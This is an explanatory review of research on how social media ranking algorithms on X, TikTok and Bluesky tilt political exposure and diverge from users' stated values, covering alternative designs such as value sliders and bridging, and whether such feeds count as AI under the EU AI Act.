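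The studies that find a conservative tilt have weaknesses too, but the better ones observed posts that X or TikTok served to users. Where they overlap with the center's claims, they find the opposite. The center lists The New York Times and CNN among the outlets X boosts, whereas in 2023 Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm cut the share of posts from liberal news outlets by more than half. X could have changed its algorithm in the following two years. Researchers could test this by recording both feeds for a large group of users, as Gauthier and colleagues did.

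### Effects on what people post

These experiments all measure how a feed affects the people who read it. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that ranking also affects the people who post. They notice which posts spread and write more like them, which gradually changes what is available to everyone. The political scientist Kevin Munger made a related argument in response to the Meta studies, saying that the audience's feedback to authors is by far the largest effect of social media.

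A short experiment with a few thousand readers can't detect how ranking changes what authors post. Suppose that 10% of political posts were angry before a platform introduced ranking, and that the share rose to 20% as authors adapted to ranking. Suppose also that the ranked feed selects angry posts, so they make up 30% of what its readers see. Researchers who move some readers to a chronological feed will find that 20% of the posts there are angry, and will conclude that ranking adds 10 percentage points. The full effect is 20 points, because without ranking only 10% of posts would be angry. The experiment misses half of the effect because both groups read posts by authors who had already adapted.

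The same problem applies to studies that compare heavier and lighter users. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026) found that using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in Americans' ability to tell true claims from false ones. That is good evidence against a large effect of a person's own use. It is weaker evidence about the effects of changes in the supply of posts, which can also reach people who rarely use these platforms.

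So far the supply argument rests more on reasoning than on measurement. The Polish party's complaint about Facebook's 2018 ranking change is one example, but it is anecdotal. A stronger test, which only a platform could run, would change the ranking for everyone in some regions or language communities, leave it unchanged in others, and track what authors posted for a year or more.

The argument doesn't predict which party will benefit. When the same formula ranks everyone's posts, one side could still gain if its creators adapt faster or already resemble what the formula rewards. On TikTok, Ibrahim and colleagues found that politicians, talk shows and news outlets dominated the largest Democratic channels, while the largest Republican channels included more independent commentators. The 50 largest Republican channels had 87 million followers in total, against 67 million for the 50 largest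 Democratic ones, although the Republican channels had published far fewer videos. A ranking system that favoured independent commentators over institutions would have helped Republicans in 2024, and it might help Democrats in a year when more of the popular commentators were on the left.

### From a tilted feed to a value in the design

A tilt towards conservatives could come from a rule written to help them, from a judgement about something else (such as how much news a feed should contain), or from how users respond to different posts. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi prefers the last explanation for X. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), he says the algorithm promotes engaging political posts, which happened to be conservative in this case.

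A ranking formula that doesn't mention politics could still favour one side if that side's posts get more replies. Suppose two posts about a tax cut each have a 0.04 chance of a like, but the conservative post has a 0.02 chance of a reply and the liberal post 0.01. With X's August 2026 weights of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply, the conservative post scores 0.12 and the liberal post 0.07. If a reply had a weight of 1, the scores would be 0.04 and 0.03, so the conservative post would still rank higher, but by a smaller margin.

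Van de Poel's account depends on what designers intended, so on his view such a formula doesn't embody a preference for conservatives, though on Klenk's it might. Both could agree that the reply weight reflects a judgement about conversation and that the political tilt results from that judgement.

X could narrow down the source of the tilt by checking its predictions separately for posts from each side. If the trained model overestimated how often people reply to conservative posts, it would be favouring them by mistake. If the predictions were equally accurate for both sides, the tilt would have to come from the weights, later score adjustments, the selection of candidate posts, or what people post and respond to.

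In 2021, Twitter published evidence of a political tilt, so anyone running the platform since then has had reason to look for one. Even if the original tilt was accidental, Winner's phrase "not not intended" could describe a later decision to leave it in place.

Even a feed with no measurable tilt would involve a political judgement, because someone has to decide what counts as balance. In the study of X, conservative posts made up 31% of the political posts in participants' chronological feeds and 34% in their algorithmic feeds. X would have had to promote conservative posts much more than it did to show equal numbers from each side, and less to match the accounts people followed.

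## Do feeds reflect what users value, and could they be built to?

Platforms commonly defend ranked feeds by saying that the feeds give people what they choose. A user who dislikes angry posts can stop replying to them, and the software will then predict fewer replies and show fewer such posts. This defence relies on revealed preference, the idea that behaviour shows what people want. A stated preference is what people say they want when asked. Economists often trust behaviour more, because survey answers may flatter the person giving them or fail to predict what that person does. But people may reply to a post because it angered them, even if they don't want to see more like it.

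### What X's users value and what X promotes

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared what people say they value with what X shows them. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants reported their values and installed a browser extension that collected posts from their For You and Following feeds.

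The researchers used a scale developed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who identified 19 basic values that people in many cultures recognise. He arranged them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. The values fall into four groups:

- Self-transcendence includes caring, equality, tolerance and protecting nature.
- Conservation means keeping things stable, and includes security, tradition and obeying rules.
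- Self-enhancement includes achievement, power and wealth.
- Openness to change includes independence, novelty and pleasure.

Epstein and colleagues used a language model to estimate how strongly each post expressed each value. They then took the posts from accounts each participant followed and measured which values made a post more likely to appear in X's For You feed. The algorithm tended to promote posts about following rules, keeping society safe and upholding tradition. It tended to demote posts about caring for others, being dependable and protecting nature.

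The researchers used rank correlations to compare these results with the participants' own values. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists put the 19 values in the same order, −1 when one list reverses the other, and about 0 when the lists are unrelated. Participants' own values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, and −0.15 with the values the algorithm promoted. People had mostly chosen accounts that shared their priorities, but the algorithm tended to pick the posts from those accounts that matched their priorities less well.

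| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values users thought it promoted | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

The lower rows suggest an explanation. People liked and reposted content that matched their values, but the content they replied to showed almost no such match, and among Democrats the relationship was slightly negative. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement, but the revised formula Twitter published in 2023 gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like. If X still used that ratio in 2024 and all other actions had been likes, replies would have supplied about two-thirds of the points (6.8 × 27 = 184, against 93 for the likes). A user who argues with posts she dislikes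 would then see more of them.

In an article for a general audience, republished by Stuff, some of the researchers called the weight on replies the "smoking gun". Their paper is more cautious and says future work must test this explanation causally. The study was observational, so nobody changed the reply weight to see whether the mismatch would shrink. Posts about security or tradition might also differ from other posts in ways the researchers didn't measure, such as who wrote them.

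The evidence about replies is also thin. It comes from 961 actions by 149 people, of which only about 65 (6.8%) were replies. The main result about promotion is based on far more data, and a second, preregistered study largely confirmed it, though in that study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive, at 0.04. The difference between the parties could arise even if X treated them the same, because an algorithm that promoted tradition and obedience for everyone would conflict more with the values of people who rank those lower.

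Likes and reposts fitted users' values fairly well, which supports part of the platforms' defence, but X, not its users, chose to give replies so much more weight. The findings don't support Stanford HAI's summary that people mostly engage with what they oppose.

### X's response

According to 404 Media, Nikita Bier, by then X's former head of product, told his followers that ranking posts by predicted replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in people's feeds, and that the company had known angry replies were bringing people more of it. He said this was no longer true because X had given the reply prediction a "15x boost" on friends' posts, and that this change had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude.

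In the published code, the change is smaller than "15x" suggests, because the bonus for mutual follows only raises the reply weight from 5 to 20, or fourfold. Bier didn't say how he measured ragebait, so outsiders can't check the tenfold reduction. The change works only by lifting friends' posts above other posts, and the weight of a reply to anyone else stays the same.

X has also built a more direct rule. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's account of the code released in December 2026, describes a 70% cut to the scores of strangers' posts that get more than seven reposts per hundred likes, or far more link clicks than usual. X labels this "negativity" and has left it switched off. The rule might catch a lot of outrage, but it could also bury posts that people care about, because reposts were the form of engagement that best matched people's values in the study by Epstein and colleagues.

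### Asking people about each post

A more direct test of the platforms' defence is to show people posts from both kinds of feed and ask which ones they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feed and the ten newest tweets from followed accounts, mixed them together, and asked about each one, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

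Users rated tweets from Twitter's ranked feed slightly higher overall than tweets from the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. The political tweets the algorithm selected were much angrier, and it also showed more tweets hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies. After reading tweets from the ranked feed, people felt worse about their political opponents.

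Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. For political tweets, then, time spent and stated preference conflicted. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they had to judge each tweet instead of scrolling past it, so the gap may not be the same size for everyone.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed made of the ten tweets, out of roughly twenty, that each user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and less partisan hostility than the engagement feed. However, nearly all of this reduction came from removing tweets by the user's opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed.

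This is a drawback of ranking by stated preference, though a pool of twenty tweets exaggerates it. Twitter's algorithm had selected half of the tweets, and the pool may have held few civil tweets from opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile and did not show people more tweets from their own side.

In a 2026 YouGov poll, *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, 38% preferred chronological feeds and 44% algorithmic ones. People who like algorithmic feeds may use social media more, or heavy use may make people like them, and a single poll can't establish which. When YouGov asked about each kind of feed separately in an earlier poll, 76% thought chronological order was a good idea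 and 48% thought algorithmic order was, so at least 24% approved of both.

Moehring and colleagues call the choice between today's default feeds and chronological ones false, because designers could rank posts by something other than engagement. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports an experiment that compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with ones based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, but they felt their time was better spent with the second kind and were more willing to pay for that service and use it again. A platform that measured only clicks would have concluded that the first kind was better.

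### Feeds with adjustable values

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built a system that lets people say which values they want in their feed. The language model GPT-4o reads each post, including its images and links, and gives it a score from 0 to 6 for each of Schwartz's 19 values. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. The software multiplies each score by its weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total:

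score = Σ (user's weight for a value × strength of that value in the post)

The calculation resembles X's weighted sum, but it scores the values a post expresses instead of the reader's predicted actions, and the user sets the weights. The table uses invented posts and three of the values. Anna gives caring a weight of 1, achievement −0.5 and tradition 0.25. Ben gives caring 0.25, achievement 1 and tradition 0.

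| Post | Caring | Achievement | Tradition | Anna's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal for a sick neighbour | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.25 |
| News of a promotion | 1 | 5 | 0 | −1.5 | 5.25 |
| Photos of a village festival | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0.5 |

Anna sees the appeal first and the promotion last, and Ben sees the promotion first.

The researchers tested whether people could recognise the result. In March 2025, 141 X users filled in a 57-question survey of their values. The software re-ranked posts from each person's own For You feed by one value they held strongly. Participants saw the re-ranked feed beside X's version, without labels, and picked the one that contained more of that value. They were right 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy was 90% when the value was caring, but 47%, about the same as guessing, when it was avoiding upsetting other people.

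In July 2025, another 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 73% of the time, compared with 62% for those who moved more than one. Moving still more made little further difference. Of the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, nearly all chose weights that broadly matched the values they had reported in the survey.

The order of the re-ranked feeds had almost no correlation with the order of X's feeds. Sorting posts by any unrelated feature, such as length, would also produce a correlation near zero, so Jahanbakhsh and colleagues go too far when they conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. The experiments show that people can steer a feed by values and notice the result. Each participant used the feed in a single session, so it remains unknown whether people would prefer such a feed after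 a month.

This study also found that posts in X's feeds most strongly expressed pleasure and novelty. That and the finding that X promotes tradition and rule-following can both be true, because Jahanbakhsh and colleagues measured what the feeds contained, while Epstein and colleagues measured how the algorithm changed the mix of posts from followed accounts. If people often post about fun, a feed can contain many such posts even when the algorithm doesn't promote them.

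Feeds ranked by values could become echo chambers. Epstein told 404 Media that a feed in which everything matches the user's values would be "a very scary and dark reality", although he suspects that many people would choose to see diverse posts. An interview in Tech Policy Press' *Can social media help depolarize divided nations* cites studies in which news selected by algorithms was no less ideologically diverse than news selected by people. These studies are somewhat reassuring about existing feeds, but a feed designed to match a user's values could be narrower. The simulation by Milli and colleagues is more relevant to such a feed and gives some reason to worry.

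Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far users can turn a value up or down, so that no one could completely remove opposing values from their feed. The limit would make feeds more varied by overriding some of the choices the sliders were meant to respect. Designers would have to decide how much variety users should see even if they want less.

### Whose idea of caring?

A slider for caring is useful only if the software and the user agree about which posts express caring. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) asked 1,079 Americans to each rate the values expressed in thirty posts, drawn from a set of 5,211 posts from X. One post said that not all disabilities are visible. Everyone who rated it saw equality in it and none saw tradition, but they disagreed widely about whether it expressed humility.

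Such disagreement was common, even though participants were trained and took a qualifying test. The average correlation between two people's ratings of the same post was only 0.20. This measure is harsh, because most posts express few values and a small difference in one rating can change the order of many others, but it is still useful for comparing people with software. The correlation between people and GPT-4o was 0.17, so the model predicted a person's ratings slightly less well than another person's ratings did. Further training on posts that most raters agreed about raised the model's correlation to 0.29.

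The researchers then asked each participant 25 questions about sample posts and used the answers to adjust the model's predictions to that person. This raised the correlation to 0.33, so a personalised model predicts someone's reading of a post better than a random stranger does, but not very well. For eight of the 19 values, people who held the value more strongly were more likely to see it in posts. Some of what the model learns about how a user reads posts therefore reflects the user's own outlook.

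The choice of list also matters. Schwartz's list is broad and psychologists have tested it in many countries, but it describes what people want in life, which may differ from what they want in a news feed. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults weighed trustworthiness against relevance, and neither is among the 19 values. The closest value, dependability, concerns loyalty to other people. A user of the sliders could ask for more tolerance or more wealth but not for more accurate news. The young adults also judged the feed as a whole, for example by whether it balanced perspectives, and a method that scores each post separately can't provide that balance.

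Even the names of the values can influence the outcome. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues simplified Schwartz's terms for their participants, changing "self-transcendence" to "selflessness" and "rule conformity" to "lawfulness", and few people would want less selflessness in their feeds. The researchers acknowledge that the list may leave out values specific to some cultures, and that language models may favour Western ones. They also warn that a platform or a government could use the same method to impose its values on everyone.

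Kraemer and her colleagues recommended that designers leave value judgements to users where possible. The sliders let users set the weights, but designers still choose the list of values, their definitions and the model applied to the posts.

### Demoting partisan hostility

A platform could pick one kind of harmful post and demote it for everyone, instead of asking each user. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested this on X during the 2024 American election campaign. *Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

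The researchers drew on eight attitudes that earlier work had identified as threats to democracy, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. A language model checked every political post in a participant's feed and flagged those that expressed at least four of the eight. Before the experiment, about a third of the political posts participants saw met this standard, which was roughly a tenth of all the posts they saw.

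The 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, installed a browser extension that could reorder their For You feed as it loaded. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved the flagged posts far down the feed for one group and inserted extra ones for another. Each group had its own control group. Like Gauthier and colleagues, the researchers didn't need X's help.

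Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to such posts | −91% | +23% |
| Change in warmth towards the other party | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |

Two degrees is a small change on a hundred-degree scale, but Piccardi and colleagues calculate that it equals about three years of growth in hostility between the US parties. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while using the feed, but this difference had disappeared when the researchers asked after the experiment. The effects on warmth did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

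The confidence intervals nearly reach zero, so the true effects could be very small. They are also too wide to show whether a modest increase in hostile posts has as large an effect as removing nearly all of them. And the experiment can't show whether the effects would last or grow over several months.

Even so, this is the clearest evidence that a specific change to ranking can reduce hostility between parties. Piccardi and colleagues changed only one thing about the feed. The experiments that moved people to chronological feeds found no reduction in hostility, perhaps because that move changes many things at once and some of the changes cancel out.

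Demoting the posts had no statistically significant effect on time spent on X, likes or reposts. But likes fell from 5.0% to 4.2% of posts and reposts from 0.7% to 0.5%, and the study was too small to tell whether these differences were due to chance. A company that earns money from advertising has little reason to adopt a ranking that drives users away. However, Milli and colleagues report that experts from seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can help to keep users.

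The method could be called paternalistic. The participants had agreed to take part, but they didn't choose which posts to see less of, and 74% said they hadn't noticed any effect. That makes the result more reliable, because people who don't notice a change are unlikely to adjust their answers to please the researchers. It also means that a company could change how millions of people feel about their political opponents without their knowledge. A defender could reply that ranking by engagement may already do this, even though nobody decided that it should. That is a good reason to reconsider the existing formula, but it doesn't settle who should choose the new one. Some of the eight categories are also disputable, since a person can oppose a compromise between parties on principle. Requiring a post to fit four of them before it is shown less protects many such posts, but users would be better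 protected if they could see the rule and switch it off.

### Ranking for agreement across groups

Another approach, which researchers call bridging, promotes content that people who usually disagree approve of, without choosing a list of values. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write short notes that correct posts or add context, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. X shows a note publicly on a post only if raters who have tended to disagree in the past rate it helpful.

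In its basic form, the software fits a formula to all the ratings:

predicted rating = constant + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's slant)

The software estimates each rater's position from the pattern of ratings, without labels for who is on the left or the right. People who tend to like the same notes get similar positions. When only one side likes a note, the formula can attribute the ratings to the note's slant, so its helpfulness score stays low. Slant can't account for approval from both sides, so a note that gets it receives a high score. X uses this score to decide whether to show the note.

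Suppose 90 raters have a position of 1 and ten have a position of −1. This example leaves out the constant and the raters' generosity. Note A has a helpfulness of 0.2 and a slant of 0.5. The large group rates it 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 and the small group rates it 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, for an average of 0.6. Note B has a helpfulness of 0.5 and no slant, so everyone rates it 0.5. A simple average would put note A first because the larger group likes it, while the bridging formula puts note B first.

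Community Notes uses this method to select notes, but a platform could rank posts in a similar way. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest bridging as a remedy for echo chambers, since it could find posts that express values a user doesn't share but would still appreciate. Bridging would also treat replies differently from X's formula, because an angry reply from an opponent doesn't signal approval.

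Tests of related designs are encouraging. Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling* describes an experiment on the platform Bluesky around the 2024 American election. Ranking by engagement increased toxic and moralised posts and made users think the country was more polarised. A second ranking limited the influence of extreme users to better represent the whole conversation. It reduced divisive posts and made people enjoy the platform more. This ranking corrects for who posts the most extreme material rather than looking for agreement between groups, so it isn't strictly bridging. University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* reports another study, suggesting that simple changes to how a feed sorts posts can increase both agreement and factual understanding.

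Agreement is not the same as truth or fairness, however. An accurate correction may never appear if one side refuses to accept it, and the corrections that matter most may be the ones people dispute along party lines. Two large groups can also agree at the expense of a third. If the main division among raters is between left and right, a post that insults a small religious minority could win approval from both sides and score well. A platform that ranked posts by bridging would therefore still need people to write rules about what it won't promote.

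## Are these systems artificial intelligence, or only simple programs?

Community Notes selects notes with a formula that fits on one line, and a chronological feed only sorts posts by time. The value sliders that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested rely on GPT-4o. People call all of these "algorithms" and often "AI". Lawmakers need a more precise term, and their definitions depend mostly on how a program was built rather than how impressive its results are.

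### Two official definitions

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, revised its definition of an AI system in 2023. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, uses nearly the same words in Article 3(1). The table gives the wording piece by piece, with explanations from the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025).

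| Wording | Found in | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "a machine-based system" | Both | Software and the hardware that runs it |
| "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | AI Act | Produces some outputs without a person controlling each one |
| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | AI Act | May keep learning while in use, but doesn't have to |
| "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Both | Has goals that developers wrote down, or that observers can work out from its behaviour |
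| "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Both | The main test, explained below |
| "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Both | A ranked feed is a set of recommendations |
| "that can influence physical or virtual environments" | Both | Has effects on the world or on other software |

These pieces, in order and with a few linking words, make up the Act's whole definition. The OECD covers autonomy and adaptiveness in a separate sentence: "Different AI systems vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment." Neither definition requires a system to understand or think.

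Ordinary software can meet most of these conditions. A chronological feed runs on machines, works without supervision and influences what people read. Inference separates AI from other programs. The Commission uses the word for both producing outputs during use and deriving the system's model during development, and it reads Article 3(1) as referring to development. Developers can derive a model through machine learning or methods based on logic and encoded knowledge. Early medical expert systems used the second approach, drawing conclusions about a patient from knowledge that doctors had supplied.

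### What the Commission excludes

Recital 12 of the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The European Commission approved its draft guidelines on the definition on 6 February 2025 and adopted them in July. They describe "basic data processing" as following fixed instructions, with no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. One example is a database search for every customer who bought a certain product last month.

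The guidelines also exclude forecasts that a very simple statistical rule could match, such as predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. By that standard, a "most popular" list that ranks posts by their average number of likes would probably not be AI, even though it uses data about users.

The most disputed exclusion concerns logistic regression, a common way to build a simple classifier. It gives each feature of a post a weight, adds up the weights of the features that are present, and turns the total into a probability:

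probability = 1 / (1 + e^−total)

Suppose a hate-speech classifier starts every post at −3, adds 2.5 if the post contains a certain slur and adds 1 if it contains the word "you". A post with the slur alone totals −0.5, which the formula converts to a 0.38 probability of being hate speech. A post with both words totals 0.5, which converts to a probability of 0.62. With a probability threshold of 0.5, the platform would remove only the second post. Developers chose the two features and the formula, and a training procedure found the three numbers.

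The Commission writes that such models can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, point out that this contradicts recital 12, under which the capacity to infer is what goes beyond basic data processing. They also find the Commission's passage hard to interpret because it concerns software that improves or speeds up optimisation methods, which has little to do with how people normally use regression.

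The drafting history of the EU's AI Act doesn't settle the question. The first draft listed techniques that counted as AI, including general statistical methods, and critics objected that the list would cover a lot of conventional software. A later draft by EU governments named logistic regression as a type of machine learning. The definition in the final text lists no techniques.

The answer could matter a great deal outside social media. The Act names credit scoring as a high-risk use, but many lenders use logistic regression for it, so the exclusion could exempt systems that lawmakers meant to regulate. Data Protection Report warned of a large effect on the Act's scope in *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties criticized the guidelines as unclear in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). The guidelines are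 not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. The European Commission plans to update the guidelines as new cases arise.

### How much the data decide

Poretschkin and Naeven propose a scale that is more useful than a yes-or-no answer. It ranks systems by how much the data, rather than the developers, determine how inputs become outputs. The filters in the table illustrate each level.

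| Level | What the data determine | A filter at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Staff write a list of banned words |
| 1 | The numbers in a fixed formula | Logistic regression on fifty words that staff picked |
| 2 | Which of the available parts to use | A procedure picks the fifty most useful words out of 10,000 |
| 3 | The structure of the rule | A decision tree works out its own series of yes-or-no questions |
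| 4 | How the system represents posts | A neural network learns its own features from raw text |

If the Commission means to exclude regression, level 1 systems fall outside the Act, level 3 and 4 systems fall inside it, and the status of level 2 systems is unclear. Poretschkin and Naeven note that one could argue for including level 1, because developers derive even a simple model's numbers from data.

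The six example systems give these results:

| System | OECD definition | AI Act, as the Commission reads it | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | No, unless applying a fixed rule counts as inferring | No | 0 |
| List of banned words | No, with the same proviso | No | 0 |
| Database of illegal images | Probably not | Probably not | 0, though arguably 3 |
| Hate-speech classifier | Yes | Yes, but doubtful if it uses logistic regression | 1 to 4 |
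| Trained engagement ranker | Yes | Yes | Usually 4 |
| Recommender trained by reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Usually 4 |

The last three are fairly easy. The Commission gives an email spam filter as an example of machine learning from labelled data, and a hate-speech classifier works in much the same way. The Commission also mentions that developers can use reinforcement learning to improve personalised recommendations in search engines.

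The guidelines are slightly ambiguous about the chronological feed. They exclude databases that sort or filter, yet they list "sorting" and "matching" among the operations that knowledge-based AI may use. The best way to reconcile the two passages is to ask what the operation is for. An expert system matches symptoms against medical knowledge to reach a conclusion that nobody gave it, whereas a chronological feed compares posting times and reaches no further conclusion.

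The image database, which compares uploads with stored fingerprints, is harder to classify. Poretschkin and Naeven place nearest neighbours, a method that also compares each new item with stored examples, at level 3. The main difference is that developers use nearest neighbours to classify unlabelled items, whereas the database is meant to find copies. If engineers trained a neural network to compute the fingerprints, that part of the system would reach level 4.

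Two word lists that behave identically can also fall into different categories. Suppose two platforms block the same fifty words. Staff at one platform wrote the list from experience, while the other used a program that picked the words most common in posts that moderators had removed. The first filter is at level 0 and the second at level 2. Poretschkin and Naeven therefore argue that one has to look at the whole development process, including the work of human experts, and not only at the finished model.

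Under the same test, the Commission would probably not count Facebook's hand-tuned EdgeRank feed formula as AI, but it would count the trained ranker that replaced it, although both ordered the same kinds of posts for the same users.

X's ranker combines a neural network at level 4 with a weighted sum whose weights are set by people. The whole system is AI because part of how it turns inputs into outputs is learned from data. But its clearest value judgements are in the weighted sum, which would not be AI by itself.

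### Is it only sorting or statistics?

The predictions that determine a feed's order come from a model that engineers trained on records of what people did. The last step of ranking is sorting, which is no more intelligent in X's feed than in a spreadsheet, but someone who calls a feed just a sorted list leaves out the trained model. One can fairly call the model's predictions statistics. A chatbot also produces its answers from probabilities learned from data, however, so this is no reason to apply the label "AI" to chatbots but not to feeds.

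A more serious objection is that calling these systems "AI" hides the company behind them. In *Artifice and Intelligence* (2022), Emily Tucker, who directs a privacy centre at Georgetown University's law school, announced that the centre would stop using the terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". She wanted its staff to describe each technology specifically and to name the companies that make and use it. Her concern applies to feeds, because the sentence "X's AI promoted an insult" leaves out the people who decided how much a reply should count in the ranking.

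The computer scientist Nello Cristianini thinks recommenders are artificial intelligence. In *The Shortcut* (2023), he treats intelligence as the ability to behave effectively in new situations, which does not require thinking like a person. A recommender does something like this when it picks a suitable video, from those uploaded that day, for someone it has no record of. *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms* (Bernstein, Christin and colleagues, 2023) states that AI decides what appears at the top of people's feeds. The paper uses "AI" and "algorithm" interchangeably, but only for machine-learning procedures that make predictions from large amounts of data, so a chronological feed would not count as AI under its usage. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* notes that some researchers equate AI with machine learning, but it uses the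 term more broadly.

Those who call feeds the most widely used AI have a good case. Facebook's feed alone has more than two billion users, and unlike a chatbot, it works without anyone asking it a question. Tucker's objection does not show that the label is false, because a writer can call the ranker AI and still say that X set its weights.

### The AI effect

Disagreement about the label comes partly from habit. In *Machines Who Think* (1979), the writer Pamela McCorduck described how critics said a computer wasn't really thinking whenever it managed a task that had seemed to need intelligence. This is now called the AI effect. Once a method is familiar and well understood, people tend to see it as ordinary computing and reserve "AI" for what machines can't yet do.

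Chess, the usual example, was a central problem in AI research for decades, and the standard approach was to search possible moves and score the resulting positions. In its guidelines, the Commission now excludes a chess program that works this way, calling it a "classical heuristic". It also suggests that long-established use can be a sign that a system does no more than basic data processing. This comes close to writing the AI effect into legal guidance. However, the Commission does not apply the idea consistently, because it still counts spam filters and early expert systems as AI.

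Age is a particularly poor test of whether feeds are AI. A ranker doesn't infer any less because people have grown used to it, and it may affect more of them. The AI effect also works in reverse, because companies have commercial reasons to market an old method as AI. Asking what the data determine is a test less affected by familiarity or marketing.

### The move to transformers

Recent changes have made it harder to describe large feeds as simple programs. Phoenix, the network behind X's ranker, is a transformer that X adapted from a language model. It uses the sequence of a user's past actions to estimate what they will do with a candidate post, much as a language model uses a sequence of words to estimate the next one.

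A related model finds posts by strangers. One network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, and a second network turns each post into another. The software multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results and keeps the posts with the highest totals. If a user's numbers are (3, 1), a post with (2, 0) gets 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6 and a post with (0, 4) gets 3 × 0 + 1 × 4 = 4. Real lists are much longer. In May 2026 X released a small trained version of its system, which uses lists of 256 numbers, so that outsiders could run it.

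Other companies have made similar changes. *TransAct* (Xia, Eksombatchai and colleagues, 2023) describes a transformer that Pinterest uses to interpret people's recent actions when it ranks their home feed. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes recommenders built at Meta that treat a user's actions as a sequence, much as a language model treats text. The largest had 1.5 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

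A ranker can share a chatbot's architecture without having its abilities. X's ranker outputs probabilities of user actions and cannot discuss a post or explain why it scored well. X uses separate software, Grox, to classify posts by topic and detect spam and violations of X's rules.

X's algorithm combines a very large neural network, the transformer, with simple programs. Before ranking, these programs remove duplicates, old posts, posts from blocked accounts and posts containing words that the user has muted. None of these steps needs a trained model.

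### What depends on the label

Whether these systems count as artificial intelligence matters less in European law than one might expect. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add recommender systems on very large social media platforms to the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023). High-risk systems have to meet the Act's strictest requirements short of a ban. Negotiators rejected the amendment, but recommenders could still come under the high-risk rules through provisions on self-employment, according to MLex's *EU’s AI Act self-employment provisions raise social media scope-creep questions*. This is presumably because some people earn their living from what a feed promotes.

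The final list does include AI intended to influence elections or how people vote. That wording would not cover a ranking system with an accidental political bias.

For the largest platforms, the AI Act mostly defers to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which applies to recommender systems whether or not they are AI. Under *Recital 118*, platforms that follow the Digital Services Act's rules on managing risk should normally count as having met the matching duties in the AI Act, except for significant systemic risks that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover.

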